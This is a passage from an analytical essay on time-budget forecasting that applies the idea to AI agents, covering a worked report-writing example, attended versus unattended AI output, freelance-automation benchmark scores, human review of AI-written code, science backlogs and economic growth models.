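The record suggests that such a forecast deserves some trust only if the activity it covers includes close substitutes. A forecast for British mobile calls alone would have missed the minutes that moved from landlines. Mokhtarian and Chen point out that some travel studies leave out walking, which made up 30 to 40% of British travel time in the 1970s. When people in such a study buy cars, their recorded travel time rises even if their actual travel time doesn't. Defining the activity too broadly doesn't help either, since all activities together always take 24 hours a day.

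The data should also cover earlier changes in technology, and large ones. Rearranging the formula for hours from the start of this report gives

e = 1 + ln(H₁ / H₀) / ln(b)

where H₀ and H₁ are the hours before and after, and b is the factor by which the task became faster. Suppose a survey could be wrong about the change in hours by 5%. If the task became only 10% faster, the estimate of e could be off by about 0.5, which is useless. If it became twice as fast, the error is about 0.07, and if ten times as fast, about 0.02. Slow changes help too. In *2050 Transportation Forecasts* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson found an earlier version of Schafer and Victor's forecast believable partly because transport infrastructure takes so long to change.

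A large population matters because individuals differ so much. With the spread Zahavi found in daily travel time, the average for a random group of 50 people could easily be 11 minutes too high or too low by chance. For 10,000 people, chance would move it by less than a minute. People in one office also share a manager and a workload, so their hours tend to rise and fall together, and their average is less reliable than that of 50 strangers.

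Finally, the tool has to change how long an activity takes but still require a person's time. A faster car still needs someone in it, so the driver's available time limits how far it goes. That limit disappears once the car can run errands without its owner, as in the Sacramento chauffeur experiment.

### A tool that halves the time to write a report

Suppose analysts at a consulting industry's many firms each write four reports a week, at four hours each, and a new tool cuts that to two hours. These are the main possibilities:

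| Assumption | Reports per week | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports stays the same (e = 0) | 4 | 8 |
| Demand rises somewhat (e = 0.5) | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Hours stay the same (e = 1) | 8 | 16 |

In the last row, the analysts might instead write four reports and put twice as much work into each. Counting reports wouldn't show the extra work, so the industry would also need to record, for example, the number of sources checked or how often clients send a report back.

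The forecaster should first check whether the whole job takes half as long. If drafting takes two of the four hours and the tool halves only that, a report now takes three hours. A fixed budget of 16 hours then yields 5.3 reports, a third more than before, rather than the 8 it would yield if the tool halved the whole job. The forecaster should count research, checking and revising as part of the job, because time saved on drafting can easily move into them.

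The best historical evidence would be timesheets from before and after word processors, spreadsheets and online search, each of which made reports quicker to produce. If analysts spent about 16 hours a week on reports throughout, 16 hours is a reasonable forecast for the industry, although any one analyst may differ widely from it. If their hours fell each time, the forecaster should expect another fall. Without such records, all three rows remain possible.

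Readers' time also limits demand. If five people spend half an hour on each report, four reports a week take ten hours of their time and eight take twenty. Clients who won't give more than ten hours will skim the reports or order fewer, which pushes e below 1 unless the extra work makes each report more useful. Weekly work hours will probably drop toward eight in the first months, while clients still want four reports, and then climb as clients ask for more or better ones. How far they climb depends mostly on the clients. If work hours are still near eight after several years and the reports are no better, the budget forecast was wrong.

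## AI that works without human time

The most serious objection to budget forecasts is that AI can work without human time. The budgets described so far limit output because each unit of the result takes some of a person's time. Someone has to load a washing machine, for example, and a consultant has to use a drafting tool. An AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself, can produce things for firms or for other programs while nobody watches. If the human time per unit is close to zero, a forecaster can know that people will spend 16 hours a week on an activity and still have almost no idea how much they will get from it.

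### Attended and unattended output

In the formula H = t × q, the time per item, t, has to include everyone's time. With an agent, that means the time spent briefing it, checking its work and using the result. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to rewrite 6,000 product descriptions. A ten-minute brief comes to 0.1 seconds per description. Reading each one for a minute would take 100 hours, so nearly all the human time would go to checking. If the owner reads 60 and publishes the rest unchecked, the job takes 70 minutes of the owner's time, or 0.7 seconds per description.

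Output is attended if a person has to read, watch, check or approve each unit before it is useful, and unattended otherwise. Legal advice, a film and a code change that awaits a colleague's approval are attended. Notes that agents pass to each other are unattended, as are software tests that run overnight and alert someone only when they fail. In terms of the owner's time, the shop's descriptions could be either, depending on how many mistakes the owner will risk.

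Automatic checking can remove the need for a person to attend to AI output. A program can check every line of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so a mathematician only has to confirm that it proves the right statement. There is no comparable checker for advertising campaigns.

People's hours limit AI output that needs their attention, such as songs. Output that doesn't need their attention depends instead on computing power, energy, materials and money, so a forecaster should start from what buyers will spend.

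### Freelance projects without a freelancer

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid work AI agents can complete alone. It uses 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including video games, product designs, architecture and data analysis. Freelancers reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

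In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects in 240. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 41.3%, equivalent to 99 projects, according to Anthropic's product page. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

With a pass rate of 41.3%, a client can't know beforehand which attempts will be good enough, so they still have to check each result. Suppose a client tries the agent first on every median-length project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. The agent then saves an average of 41.3% of 11.5 hours, or about 4 hours and 45 minutes per project, minus the time the client spends checking. At a pass rate of 2.5%, the saving before checking was only 17 minutes. Few clients could check a project in 17 minutes, but many could do it in under four hours, so a higher pass rate can quite suddenly make an agent worth trying.

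Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much the total cost of the projects would fall if each went to the cheapest producer able to complete it. That figure assumes someone already knows which attempts succeeded. Judging success was easier for the evaluators than it would be for a client, because the evaluators could compare the agent's work with a finished version.

The 41.3% also doesn't apply to all freelance work. The researchers left out projects that required physical labor, conversations with people or a long wait for results, and the final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. But an agent gets no credit for a project it nearly finishes, although a freelancer could save a lot of time by starting from that work.

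### Human review of code

Software is further along. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review the code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80% as of May 2026. Code written by AI can still take human time, because a developer may have to specify, correct and approve a change even when AI writes every line. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

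The share of changes that need a person matters more for output than the share of code that AI writes. If developers have H hours, a fraction a of changes needs a person, and each of those takes m hours, the team can complete

q = H / (a × m)

If m stays the same, a team in which 88% of changes need a person can complete 14% more changes than one in which all of them do. Compared with that same baseline, a team can complete twice as many changes at 50%, ten times as many at 10% and a hundred times as many at 1%. Going from 88% to 50% raises output by three quarters, while going from 10% to 1% raises it tenfold, so most of the gain comes when few changes still need a person.

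In practice m changes too. Agents will probably take over the easy changes first, which leaves people with the ones that take longest. But AI also shortens the work people still do. Google said that agents and developers had completed one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

People can also give each change less time by handing over larger jobs. Anthropic describes how its employees progress from fixing a broken button, to finding out why a network is slow, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. In the company's tests, Fable 5.2 worked for days on loosely specified engineering tasks and coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. A developer who reads only the final result skips nearly everything those subagents produce.

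Some research already works this way. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents at the lab control part of its computing power, which they use to choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab hasn't disclosed how large that part is. These experiments are limited by the computing power the lab allots, not by its researchers' hours.

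It is less clear how much this speeds up the lab's progress. In October 2026, DeepMind reported no significant acceleration. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes a late November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He may have been describing newer work, but a lab can also release models more often without improving them faster.

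### Untested ideas in science

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in Britain and the United States, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research. This is consistent with a behavioral budget for research, and the extra hours should produce more results unless something else limits output.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and has the staff and equipment to test eight, so its backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still tests eight and the backlog grows by twelve a month. The laboratory benefits only if AI helps it choose better hypotheses to test.

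The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and Google, which sells AI, led it. Testing can also get faster, judging by the quarter whose backlog shrank, and probably does so most easily where the experiments run on a computer. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that AI has helped less in physical laboratories. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says that the tasks AI does less well still hold back discovery.

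Checking also takes up scientists' time. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a correction or an explanation. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed greater expertise. The messages don't show checks made elsewhere, such as rerunning an analysis, and the scientists presumably read most of the answers they didn't reply to. If the hardest requests need the most follow-up, much of the checking falls to experienced researchers, whose time is scarcest.

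### What might set the pace

Researchers disagree about how long people will limit AI's effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these effects will be slow and gradual even if AI's abilities advance rapidly, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. Narayanan's slides on the argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed. For example, a product has to be reliable as well as capable, and factories had to reorganize before electricity made much difference to them.

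Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades and most work to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, so people's working hours would still limit output. In one of his examples, radiology, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training for the profession. Forecasters now expect it to grow for decades, even though Narayanan knows of no ability in which radiologists clearly outperform AI.

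Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects doesn't count against it. Evidence that firms had quickly stopped checking AI's work or needing staff would count against it. Their argument is weakest where nobody has to change a habit. A firm may not notice when its software supplier replaces a feature with an agent, and a new company that relies on agents from the start has no routines to reorganize. But the new company still needs customers, and somebody has to be legally responsible for what it sells.

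Economists who model full automation reach a very different forecast. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review these models, many of which start from a standard formula for total output:

Y = ((A × K)^ρ + (B × L)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is capital, which includes machines and computers, L is human labor, and A and B measure the productivity of capital and labor, respectively. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). The table sets A, B and L to 1 and shows output relative to its level with one unit of capital.

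| Units of capital | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 266 | 500.5 |

With σ at 0.5, output can't double however many machines the economy adds, because human labor is limited. With σ above 1, each addition to capital produces output that can be invested in more capital, so output can grow forever with a fixed number of workers. The growth rate approaches the savings rate multiplied by A. If people save 20% of output and a unit of capital produces 0.3 units a year, growth approaches 6% a year, ignoring wear and tear. In these models, wages shrink toward zero as a share of output, and AI that also does research speeds up growth further.

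Trammell and Korinek note that past estimates put σ well below 1, so the models in which human hours no longer limit output require AI to change how the economy works. They don't estimate how likely that is, but cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who do. If AI that matches skilled people at every cognitive task arrives this century, Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about a 50% chance that economic growth becomes at least ten times as fast.

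Charles Jones, an economist who wrote about weak links with Christopher Tonetti, argues that the slowest necessary task limits how fast the whole project can go. Suppose developing a product takes ten steps of a week each, one after another, and AI makes them instant one at a time. The first step it takes over cuts the project from ten weeks to nine, and the ninth cuts it from two weeks to one. The project is then ten times as fast, but it can't get faster while the last step takes a person a week. If Jones is right, growth will be modest for a long time, with human work concentrated in the steps that remain.

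The arithmetic of full automation is similar. When inputs are strong complements, Trammell and Korinek's models give Baumol's result, in which the slowest-growing input limits growth. The disagreement is about whether some necessary task will always need a person. The backlog in science and the review of code fit Jones's account so far. But the number of steps that need a person can fall quickly, as the freelance projects show, and people sometimes drop a step, as the shop owner did by leaving most of the descriptions unread.

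### If paid work mostly disappears

Even if machines could produce everything without human labor, people would still have 24 hours a day. The average American aged 15 or over spends 3.32 of them on paid work and would have to spend that time on something else. The time diaries allow a crude guess at how much would go to leisure. People aged 75 and over do 4.57 fewer hours of paid work a day than those aged 35 to 44 and have 3.50 more hours of leisure, which is about three quarters of the difference in work. At that rate, an end to paid work would raise the average American's leisure by about 2.5 hours, to 7.7 hours a day.

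Retired people are a poor guide to how jobless 40-year-olds would use their time, because the 40-year-olds are more likely to have children at home and be in good health. Parents might spend more of the freed time on their children, and young adults might study for longer, as they did when their paid hours fell in the twentieth century. A 50% rise in leisure also looks small compared with how much AI could produce to fill it.

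The travel budget would be a less useful guide. Twin Cities workers who stopped commuting didn't make up the lost travel, so an end to paid work would probably cut daily travel time. Comfortable driverless cars might push it back up.

Spending shares would depend on who receives the income. If wages become a tiny share of output, a household that owns no capital and receives no public support can't spend a steady share on anything. A household on a small public payment would spend much of it on food, as Engel's law predicts, while the owners of the machines would spend a very small share of their income on food. A forecaster would need to know how governments tax and redistribute income before using these shares.

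Some benefits of AI would take hardly any of people's time. People can enjoy cleaner air or a warmer house without setting aside time, and a medicine that prevents years of illness gives them more usable time. Other benefits take the provider's time as well as the recipient's. If people still want human teachers, nurses and musicians when machines can do those jobs, some paid work will survive, and the amount will depend on how many hours of other people's attention they want to buy.
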